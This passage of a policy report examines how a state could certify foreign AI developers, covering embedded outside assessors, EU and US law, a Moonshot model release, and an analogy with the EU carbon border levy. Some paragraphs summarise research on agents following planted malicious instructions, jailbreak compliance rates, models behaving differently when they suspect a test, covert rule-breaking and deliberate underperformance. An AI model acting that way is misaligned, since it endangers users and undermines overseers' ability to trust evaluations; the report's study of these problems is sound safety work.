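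| Assessor | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions |
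| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Of OpenAI's other two assessors, METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. The other, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. S could give Goodfire's work little weight as an audit, however useful it is to OpenAI.

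Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

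The rules on conversations with employees could matter as much as redactions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. An employee's warning could therefore direct the assessors to a problem but might never appear in the report that S reads.

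METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on missing evidence. This disclosure keeps readers from being misled about the basis for a finding, but they still can't check the finding themselves.

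Companies can also influence when results appear and which assessors can publish freely. OpenAI's protocols include periods for "responsible disclosure", and the company can ask assessors to delay publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over publication until at least early October. Anthropic told Reuters that its established reviewers decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. A newly accredited verifier from S would presumably count as a new firm.

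Six American companies made a more general promise in the White House accord, which they signed in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, so S would learn nothing about the company's safety from its having done so.

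### Reliance by a foreign regulator

If A had one of these arrangements, S could use the assessor's report as evidence, but not as a certificate. Each assessor answers questions it has agreed with the company, and these may not match S's requirements. For example, Transluce is studying whether OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, so even an excellent report might not cover how well OpenAI guards its weights.

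Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to narrow the gap. The developer would make specific safety claims, and the assessors would try to verify or refute them in public. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo is examining the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. S could write its own list of claims and require the assessor to answer each one, with "not established" as the answer where the assessor had too little access.

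S would also want the full report. OpenAI has agreed that a safety committee of its foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. A developer could give S's regulator a copy on similar terms, but its home government might object to the evidence leaving the country. S could instead accredit the assessor and accept its conclusions without seeing all the evidence. S would then rely on the assessor's competence and independence. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so an assessor can work with a developer and a foreign regulator at the same time.

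None of this helps much with a developer that gives outside assessors no access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published since 2023. The 12 written in partnership with a developer all concern American models. METR produced the other three, on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, without the companies' involvement.

### Tests without the developer's help

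The US government has tested Chinese models in the same way. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Its staff downloaded the weights, ran the models on their own servers, and compared them with four American models on 19 sets of tests. The tests covered ability in subjects such as software engineering and hacking, resistance to misuse, and the presence of Chinese government narratives in the answers.

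The largest gaps were in security. CAISI tested models as agents carrying out a user's task and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent deceptive emails or stole passwords within the simulation. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

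The evaluation drew criticism for how officials used it. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), the software developer Eric Hartford objected that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code and had treated ordinary weaknesses in an openly published model as a threat to national security. The comparison was also uneven, because CAISI tested the closed American models through their developers' services, which can add protections, but tested DeepSeek's weights without any protections that DeepSeek's service might add.

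This criticism does not make the numbers wrong. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights gets the version CAISI tested, so the 94 percent figure is relevant to that company. The figure is less informative about DeepSeek's hosted service, so a certificate would have to specify whether it covered the weights or the service. S would also need to separate safety tests from tests of political content. Otherwise, a developer that failed could reasonably suspect that it had failed over political content rather than safety.

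Tests of ability are also limited because they can prove that a model can do something, but not that it can't. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't get the best out of the model. OpenAI notes that results depend on the harness, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, and that a standard harness can understate what a model can do. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A developer knows its model better than S's testers do, so tests done without the developer's help are more likely to miss dangerous abilities than to exaggerate them.

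Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call for protecting both sides, because developers want to hide their models from evaluators and evaluators also need to hide their test questions from developers. If S tests B's hosted model, its questions pass through B's computers, and B could save them and train its next model on the answers. If the model's weights are published, S can avoid this problem by running the tests on its own machines.

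### Models that suspect a test

Even if a developer is honest, its model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

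There is experimental evidence that models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. Training cut the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a varied set of tests. But the researchers also found that a model took fewer covert actions when its reasoning treated the situation as a test, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

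This could weaken a certificate. For example, if S runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no bad behaviour, it can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar situations. But if the model recognised 960 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 40 are evidence of how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. With no failures in 40 tests, S can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 7 percent.

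That is a pessimistic reading of the Institute's figure. S is concerned with whether a model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use. A model that treated every setting as a possible test, including work in a hospital, might behave well in both. A model that detected a test might not have done anything wrong if it hadn't detected it. S can't tell from the score alone which of these is true.

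Tests of ability are less affected by what a model believes about its surroundings, because a model that writes a working attack on a computer network has shown that it can. A model might still deliberately underperform. S can reduce this risk by retraining the model to do the task as well as it can, but only if S has the weights or the developer's help.

To certify behaviour, S therefore needs evidence from inside the company. Assessors can read the model's private reasoning and compare it with records of how the model behaved in real internal use. Transluce's terms include access to raw reasoning, and Apollo plans to study whether that reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion. A foreign regulator that tests only through the public service usually sees neither the full reasoning nor the records.

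### How EU law treats foreign providers

The European Union already judges developers individually. Its AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act has no procedure for exempting or excluding a provider based on the quality of its home state's rules. A and B therefore have the same duties as C under EU law.

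All providers must document how they built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this threshold, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

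A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling there. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and responds to the Commission's AI Office. If the provider breaks its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the Office why. This gives the EU someone its courts can reach, although the representative may know only what the provider tells it.

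Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from appointing a representative and from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that alters a published model becomes the provider of a new model, as a rule of thumb, only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than that. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat the European company as the model's provider.

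Most developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter asks the makers of models with systemic risk to write a safety framework, have independent evaluators test each model, and send the AI Office a report on it. A signatory can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Developers who don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

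The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change these dates. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require access to the source code. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

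These powers are better suited to reviewing documents and testing models than to audits, because they do not allow the Commission to enter an office in another country. The Commission could ask B for its security records and fine it for lying, but it would struggle to detect the lie, and to collect the fine if B had no assets in Europe. Withdrawal would stop B's hosted service, but not the use of weights already downloaded. The EU has thus written the developer-level approach into law but cannot yet check everything it requires.

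### Bills before the US Congress

American law is less settled. California's 2025 frontier AI law applies to developers based on how much computation they use, and its heavier duties also depend on their revenue. It makes no exception for foreign companies. In early December 2026, three major proposals were still under discussion in Congress, the newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

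Three legislative proposals differ in what they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

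Their main tools would not all work equally well on foreign developers. The government could refuse to approve a hosted service from Beijing as readily as one from San Francisco, but placing evaluators in a Beijing office would need China's permission, and damages awarded by an American court could be hard to collect there. If Congress applied the same duties to everyone, a foreign developer might be unable to comply with some of them, however willing it was. The House committees' proposal to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work is instead based on country of origin, so even a careful Chinese developer could do nothing to qualify.

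### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A certifier would face cases like Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent.

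A certifier would first have to confirm that Moonshot removed the material. It would need to see the rule Moonshot used to select the material, sample what Moonshot removed and what it kept, and check training records to make sure the released model was trained on the filtered data. Outsiders can't establish this by questioning the model, because a model can acquire hacking skills from ordinary programming texts. The records are in China, so the certifier would need Moonshot's cooperation and the Chinese government's consent.

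The 90.5 percent figure presumably describes a version trained without the filter. To check the filter's claimed effect, a certifier would want to test both versions with the same harness and the same number of attempts. It would also need fresh problems that neither version could have seen in training. If the claim held up, the filter would have doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the filtered model would still solve about two and a half times as many problems as its predecessor.

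Whether Moonshot deserved a certificate would then depend on S's standard. If S rewards careful practice, it counts in a developer's favor to give up some performance to prevent misuse, which B would not do. If S instead limits hacking ability, the filter helps only if it brings the model below the limit, and 81 percent might be far above it. S could reasonably credit Moonshot's conduct and still refuse to certify the model.

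Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the launch. Until then it could watch for suspicious requests, block customers and fix safeguards that failed. None of these protections come with downloaded weights, so any part of a certificate that relied on them would no longer hold for copies that people run themselves.

The effects of filtering training data stay in a model's weights, and there is some evidence that they can last. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the data used to train language models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens of relevant text, meant to restore the knowledge. They held out much longer than models protected by other methods. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with the question, as a search tool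 might.

Those models were small, and the result may not carry over to hacking. Building a weapon can depend on particular facts that a filter removes, but hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. An attacker would also have much less to restore in a model that already solves 81 percent of the problems.

S could measure this as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, by retraining the model on hacking material and connecting it to good tools. S would certify the model only if the most dangerous version S could produce stayed within the limit. The test would be most useful before publication, when Moonshot could still withhold the weights. After 4 November, S could no longer use the test to keep the model from attackers, but could still use it to decide whether companies in S should build on the model and how urgently hospitals and banks there needed to strengthen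 their defences.

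## Presumption and individual proof: plant-level emissions data at the EU border

Many developers will give S no usable evidence. Some will refuse, and others will still be waiting for an auditor when they want to start selling. S needs a rule for these cases, and the EU has written one for heavy industry. Under its carbon border levy, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), importers pay for the carbon dioxide that foreign plants emitted while making their goods. The importer pays for a plant's actual emissions if the plant proves them, and otherwise for an amount that the European Commission has set in advance and deliberately made high.

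The levy covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. EU producers of these goods need permits for their emissions, and the levy is meant to stop them from losing business to countries where polluting is free, or moving there. It has applied to imports since 1 January 2026, but no importer has paid it yet. The Commission will start selling the necessary certificates on 1 February 2027 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*), and the first declarations are due by 30 September 2027 (European Accreditation, *The EU CBAM and the role of accreditation*). For now, CBAM is better evidence about how to write such a rule than about how firms respond to it.

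### From the plant to the importer's declaration

The plant's operator writes a monitoring plan, records the plant's fuel and materials, and works out how much carbon dioxide it emitted per tonne of each product. If the plant rolls steel sheet from slabs it bought elsewhere, the operator must also count the emissions from making the slabs. An accredited verifier checks the operator's report. The importer then declares the verified figure and hands over one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The price of a certificate follows the price of EU permits.

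Importers can deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid at home. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, Neder (2026) expects this deduction to be very small for Chinese goods, because Chinese plants receive free permits. Apart from this deduction, a plant's verified emissions figure does not depend on how well its home state regulates it.

If the plant can't supply a verified report, the importer must use the default value (Irish EPA, *Accreditation and Verification*). If it can, the importer may use either the verified figure or the default. The climate think tank Sandbag (2024) has linked this choice to resource shuffling, in which exporters send their cleanest goods to the EU and the rest elsewhere. Electricity is an exception, as importers normally use default values and can declare actual emissions only if they meet extra conditions.

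Verifiers are mostly private firms, and each needs accreditation from one of the EU's national accreditation bodies. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (European Commission, 2025), a firm from outside the EU can apply to any national body that offers the service. Assessors from that body visit the applicant's offices, read a sample of its files and watch its staff carry out checks. Accreditation lasts at most five years. According to *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification* (Haas, 2026), a report on a British steel certifier, a verifier also can't sell carbon advice to a plant it checks.

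The verifier has to be confident, though not certain, that the operator's report contains no material error. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) sets the threshold for a material error at 5 percent of a product's emissions per tonne, but verifiers may judge smaller errors material. For a plant that emits 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the threshold is 0.07 tonnes. At a carbon price of 75 euros, an error of that size would change the charge by about 5 euros per tonne of steel.

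The same regulation requires the verifier to visit the plant in person in the first year. The next year it can make a virtual visit instead if it understands the plant well, considers the risk of error low and can get all the information it needs remotely. The plant must also not have significantly changed its processes, energy supply or inputs. The verifier can skip the visit altogether only after physical visits in two earlier years. Power stations that emit no greenhouse gases need only one visit in five years.

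A verifier can also make a virtual visit if extraordinary and unforeseeable events prevent a visit in person. A government's standing refusal to admit inspectors would probably not qualify, because it is foreseeable. Plants in that country would then have to accept the default value, however clean they were. CBAM therefore depends on the home state's cooperation, just as American audit inspections in China do.

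### A shortage of verifiers

The EU started charging for emissions before it had anyone to verify them. *When will the first CBAM verifiers be accredited?*, by the consultancy GreenSutra, cites a Commission table of 7 October 2026 in which 24 national bodies had agreed to accredit verifiers and 18 were ready to take applications. An earlier version of the table, *State of play CBAM accreditation*, listed only 13 as ready. The Commission expected the first accreditations around September but had published no list of verifiers by 11 October.

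Two verifiers announced their accreditation in November. Pollution Online's *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation* (2026) reports that Germany's accreditation body approved TÜV SÜD on 18 November. A week later CARES, the British certifier, announced that the Dutch body had approved it, but only until December 2027. Nobody seems to have published the total number of accredited verifiers or verified plants. Probably no plant has a finished report for 2026 yet, because the report normally covers the whole calendar year.

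In July, Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* described a shortage of verifiers as a bottleneck for Asian makers of stainless steel. Luxembourg's environment portal advises importers to plan their 2026 costs using default values. Firms that already check emissions for the EU's permit system may ease the shortage, since Neder expects them to get fast-track approval and they can delegate work to Chinese companies.

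### How the Commission set the default values

The Commission sets a default value for each product and country of origin. It explains its reasons in the regulation's preamble, which the Norwegian legal site Europalov reproduces in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025). If importers could use a default lower than a plant's true emissions, the levy would undercount those emissions. The Commission therefore adds a mark-up to allow for plants that emit more than their country's average. It could not verify foreign plant data well enough to measure how far such plants differ from the average, so it used the variation among EU plants instead.

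The mark-up is 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028, according to IISD's guide for exporters, *Navigating the European Union’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026). Fertilisers have a lower mark-up and electricity has none. The Commission phased in the mark-up partly because it expected too few verifiers at first and did not want to charge firms the full penalty before they had a practical way to avoid it.

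The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, estimated the default values with a model that used public energy statistics. When the Commission published a first draft in November 2025, companies and member states objected that some values were too low. EUROMETAL's *EU Commission looks to update methodology for CBAM default values* reports that the aluminium industry found the figures for Brazil, Egypt, Turkey, the United States and several other countries very low compared with commercial data. The Commission conceded that it had made calculation mistakes, that the energy statistics could contain errors, and that the model missed part of the supply chain for some stainless steel.

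The dispute also followed commercial interests. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* reports that European steelmakers thought the values were too low, particularly for China, while importers thought they were too high, particularly for Indonesia. European steelmakers benefit from a high default for China whether or not it is accurate.

With weeks to go, the Commission compared its estimates with the emissions data that importers had reported during a trial period. Where it had more than 30 figures for a product from one country, and that country supplied more than 3 percent of imports, it calculated the 90th percentile, the level that nine-tenths of the reported figures did not exceed, and made this the new default if it was higher than the Research Centre's estimate. The Commission limited changes to 400 percent in case the reported data were wrong. For goods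 without reliable data from either source, it planned to use the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne.

A default at the 90th percentile is well above what a typical plant emits, even before the mark-up, so most plants it covers would benefit from proving their actual emissions. But a plant that can't find a verifier overpays by more than the official 10 percent mark-up.

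The haste led to more errors. In July 2026 the Commission issued a correction, which Europalov reproduces in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026). Staff had copied some values wrongly, including those for several Taiwanese steel products. They had also left out values for certain goods from Albania, Zimbabwe and five other countries, so importers had to use a general value at least as high as the missing one. The Commission made the correction retroactive. An error in a default value affects every plant that relies on that value, but a plant with verified data can avoid the error without waiting for a correction.

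An input of unknown origin gets the default of the country with the highest emissions for that input. Otherwise, a steel mill that buys slabs from a country with a high default could lower its bill by pretending not to know where they came from.

### A plant that emits 1.4 tonnes

Suppose a plant emits 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, the default for its country is 2.0 tonnes, and the carbon price is 75 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide. With proof of the plant's emissions, the importer pays 1.4 × 75 = 105 euros per tonne of steel. Without proof, the importer pays 2.0 × 75 = 150 euros before the mark-up on the default, and the charge rises with the mark-up.

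| Year of import | Default with mark-up | Charge without proof | Saving from proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.2 tonnes | 165 euros | 60 euros |
| 2027 | 2.4 tonnes | 180 euros | 75 euros |
| 2028 | 2.6 tonnes | 195 euros | 90 euros |

These figures leave out a large deduction, so real bills in the first years will be much smaller. The EU still gives its own producers some free permits, and importers get a matching reduction that shrinks as the free permits disappear. In OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote*, the factor for this reduction falls from 97.5 percent in 2026 to 77.5 percent in 2029. If the reduction were the same with and without proof, the savings in the table would not change.

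If a plant emits 2.5 tonnes, its importer would pay 187.50 euros on the true emissions but 165 euros on the 2026 default, so the importer saves money by not proving the true figure. By 2028 the default costs 195 euros, so proof is worthwhile if it costs the plant less than 7.50 euros.

Much of the cost of proof does not depend on how much the plant exports. If the cleaner plant spends 30,000 euros a year on measurement and verification, it needs to export 500 tonnes in 2026 to break even, and 333 tonnes in 2028. Neder similarly estimates that, for real flat steel, default values may be cheaper than actual data for exports below 550 tonnes a year in 2026, and below 350 tonnes in 2034.

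### How a default sorts firms

The default presumption is what the importing state assumes about a firm that has not proved its own case. CBAM presumes a plant that has not proved its emissions to be somewhat dirtier than its country's average. The choice of presumption also influences which firms come forward, because only firms that are better than presumed gain from proving their case.

In this example, five plants each export one tonne of steel and emit 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The carbon price is again 75 euros, and proof costs each plant 20 euros. The state adds no mark-up and always sets the default at the average emissions of the plants that have not yet proved theirs.

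| Round | Unproved plants | Default | Saving from proof, before its cost | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.0 | 75 euros at 1.0; 37.50 at 1.5 | 1.0 and 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.5 | 37.50 euros at 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5, 3.0 | 2.75 | 18.75 euros at 2.5 | Nobody |

The plant at 2.0 tonnes had no reason to prove its emissions in the first round because the default equalled them. After the two cleanest plants left, the average rose and this plant could save money by leaving too. Economists call this process unravelling. It stops in the third round because the plant at 2.5 tonnes would spend 20 euros to save 18.75. If proof were free, that plant would also leave, and the state could infer that the last one emitted 3.0 tonnes without inspecting it.

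If proof cost 40 euros, three plants would stay on the default instead of two, because the plant at 2.0 tonnes would save only 37.50 euros by proving its emissions, even after the default had risen to 2.5. A mark-up would lead more plants to prove their emissions. With 10 percent added to the final default of 2.75, the plant at 2.5 tonnes would save about 39 euros with proof and would stop using the default. The last plant would then face a default of 3.3 tonnes, and even it could save 22.50 euros by proving that it emits 3.0.

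### The economics of unravelling

*Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Hemous, Cicala and Olsen, 2022) works out when a government gains from starting this process. The government knows an industry's total emissions and each firm's output, but it doesn't know what an individual firm emits unless the firm verifiably discloses it. Each firm can pay a tax on its certified emissions, or a tax on its output based on the average emissions rate of the uncertified firms. After each round, the government subtracts the certified emissions from the total and recalculates the average. In the basic model, firms compete perfectly and differ only in how much they pollute per unit of output.

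Sorting the firms does not by itself reduce pollution. In the five-plant example, the charges total 750 euros both before and after certification. The dirty plants pay what the clean plants save, and three plants have spent a total of 60 euros on proof. The benefit comes from how plants and buyers respond afterwards. A certified plant saves 75 euros for every tonne of carbon dioxide it stops emitting, while an uncertified one saves almost nothing, and buyers may switch to the cleaner plants because their steel now costs less. *Certification as a Rationale for Voluntary Agreements* (González, 2011) presents an earlier model in which voluntary certification can do harm because each firm decides for its own benefit.

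Hemous and colleagues first applied their analysis to methane leaks from oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. They estimated that an extra charge on output would reduce emissions by about 4 percent, while a tax on emissions would reduce them by 80 percent and leave society about $1.2 billion better off for each year's new wells. In this industry the benefits of certification grow as more sites join, so they expect that every site would end up joining a voluntary scheme, and that its result would come close to that of a compulsory one.

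Their estimate for steel is less encouraging. They modelled trade between Brazil and the rich countries of the OECD, and found that the best possible certification scheme would achieve nearly three-quarters of the gains from a global carbon tax. But when clean Brazilian plants concentrate on certified exports, dirtier plants expand to supply the customers the clean ones no longer serve. Hémous and colleagues call this "backfilling". When every plant was free to certify, the scheme did slightly worse than an ordinary border charge with no individual proof, so they suggest limiting who may take part. The abstract of the latest version, by Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2026), keeps the methane result but not the steel estimate, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the three-quarters figure.

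Under CBAM, as in this model, firms can prove their own emissions, but CBAM's default does not rise automatically when clean plants stop using it. The Commission fixed the values in advance and has until December 2027 to revise them. Suppose the five plants face a fixed default of 2.0 tonnes plus CBAM's mark-ups, and proof still costs 20 euros. In 2026 only the two cleanest plants prove their emissions. By 2028 the plant at 2.0 tonnes does too, but the dirtiest plant, at 3.0 tonnes, still gets a discount, paying 195 euros when its true emissions would cost 225. Defaults at the 90th percentile reduce this discount for the goods that have them.

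The Commission also knows less than the government in the model. To recalculate the average as plants leave, it would need reliable totals for each foreign industry, and the dispute over the first draft showed how uncertain its estimates are. A fixed default with a mark-up is cruder, but exporters can plan around a known price.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

S could use the same basic arrangement for AI developers. It would announce what it assumes about developers that haven't supplied evidence, impose a burden based on that assumption, and let any developer avoid the burden by supplying evidence. S wouldn't need legal power over developer B in state N, and the careful developer A would have a reason to come forward.

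CBAM's arithmetic is much harder to copy. Carbon dioxide is one quantity with agreed units, and a tonne from a clean plant does the same damage as a tonne from a dirty one, so the Commission can add emissions up and average them. A developer's safety includes how well its models resist misuse, how well it guards their weights and whether it can keep the models under control. These qualities have no common unit, and excellent safeguards against misuse don't compensate for easily stolen weights, so an average across them would mean little. S also doesn't know the total risk from all developers, so it can't work out the average for those that remain unproved.

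A fee would also do less good for AI than for carbon. An importer that pays for two tonnes of carbon dioxide has paid roughly for the harm, and someone else can cut two tonnes more cheaply. A fee paid by B would not protect a hospital from an attacker using B's model. For serious risks, S's default would have to restrict what a developer without individual proof can do.

Such a default could be both punitive and informative if S based it on evidence about comparable developers and published its reasoning. For example, S could test the hacking ability of published models trained with a similar amount of computation, and assume that an unproved model is as capable as the best of them. It could also assume that the model's safeguards are as easy to remove as the weakest it has tested, and that thieves can get the weights. Each assumption would bring its own restriction, such as a ban on selling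 to hospitals and banks, or a requirement to run the service through a cloud company that S supervises.

A developer could get these restrictions lifted one at a time. If A proved that its weights were secure, S would lift the restriction based on fear of theft and keep the others until A had addressed the concerns behind them too. S could also adapt the EU's rule on unknown inputs and treat any question a developer left unanswered as if the answer were bad. Otherwise, B could submit only the evidence that helped its case.

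S could ban every unproved developer, which would create the strongest incentive to seek proof. But if S had as few verifiers as the EU had in November 2026, a ban would keep A out until it found one. The EU admits unproved steel at a price, and raises the price as verifiers become available. S could likewise begin with light restrictions for low-risk uses and tighten them as it accredited more verifiers. For a model that could do grave damage, S might decide that even a short period of light restrictions was too dangerous.

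### Reasons for silence

Unravelling lets a state draw conclusions from silence only if the silent firms could have proved their case at a reasonable cost. A steel plant that exports 300 tonnes a year may stay silent because verification costs more than it saves, even if it is the cleanest plant in the country. A small AI developer could be in the same position, since a security audit may cost it nearly as much as it would cost a company with a hundred times its revenue.

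Secrecy is another innocent reason, and it matters more for AI than for steel. Even Anthropic, which had invited METR in, held back evidence that could help its competitors. Steel exporters have a milder version of the problem. Neder warns that importers may ask their suppliers for more detailed emissions reports than CBAM requires, to protect themselves if the data are wrong. A supplier can avoid this by covering the risk with a cash deposit or bank guarantee. An AI developer could offer S a guarantee too, but it would only help with losses that money can repair.

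The effect on S's conclusions can be large. Suppose again that N has seven careful developers and three careless ones. If all seven careful developers prove their case, S can infer that the silent three are careless. If cost or secrecy stops three of the careful ones, six developers stay silent and half are careless. If N's government forbids all ten to share evidence, 30 percent of the silent developers are careless, the same share as before S introduced its rule.

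S can learn more from a developer's silence if it removes the innocent reasons for it. It could pay for a small developer's first evaluation, or let an accredited verifier examine secret evidence and report only its conclusions. S would then have better grounds to suspect a developer that refused a free and confidential evaluation. But neither offer would help if N had forbidden its developers to accept, and S would have to base its presumption on what it knew about N.

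## Free-riding by firms and by states

When developer A gives state S proof of safety, the proof covers only what A submitted. A's other models may be less safe, and the other developers in its home state, N, may be as careless as before. Critics of developer-level certificates complain that a firm can certify what it exports and leave the rest of its business unchanged, and that N can keep foreign markets open for its best firms without regulating any developers. Both are forms of free-riding, which means benefiting from others' precautions, or from market access, without taking precautions of one's own.

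### Resource shuffling in steel and cement

Under the EU's carbon levy, the first kind of free-riding is resource shuffling, which can cut importers' bills while total emissions stay the same.

Suppose a company owns two steel plants that each make 100,000 tonnes a year. One emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the other emits 3. The company sells half its steel in the EU, drawing equally on both plants. At 75 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide, and ignoring the reduction for free permits, its importers pay 15 million euros a year. If the company instead supplies the EU entirely from the clean plant, they pay 7.5 million. The dirty plant then supplies its other customers, and the company still emits 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

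California ran into this problem with electricity. When its carbon market began in 2013, the state banned resource shuffling by companies that import power, but it also exempted many transactions. Cullenward (2014), in *Leakage in California's Carbon Market*, argued that these exemptions were broad enough to defeat the ban. A utility could drop a contract with a coal plant in another state, buy cleaner power and report lower emissions, while the plant kept running for other customers.

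Some kinds of shuffling need only one plant. Sandbag pointed out in its response to a 2025 Commission consultation that the levy treats scrap metal as free of emissions. A steelmaker can therefore put its best scrap into steel for the EU and less of it into steel for other markets. A cement maker can replace some of the clinker, the most carbon-intensive ingredient, with industrial waste such as slag in cement for export to the EU, and keep selling ordinary cement at home. A factory can sign a contract with an existing wind farm and count its electricity as clean, though the country generates no more wind power than before.

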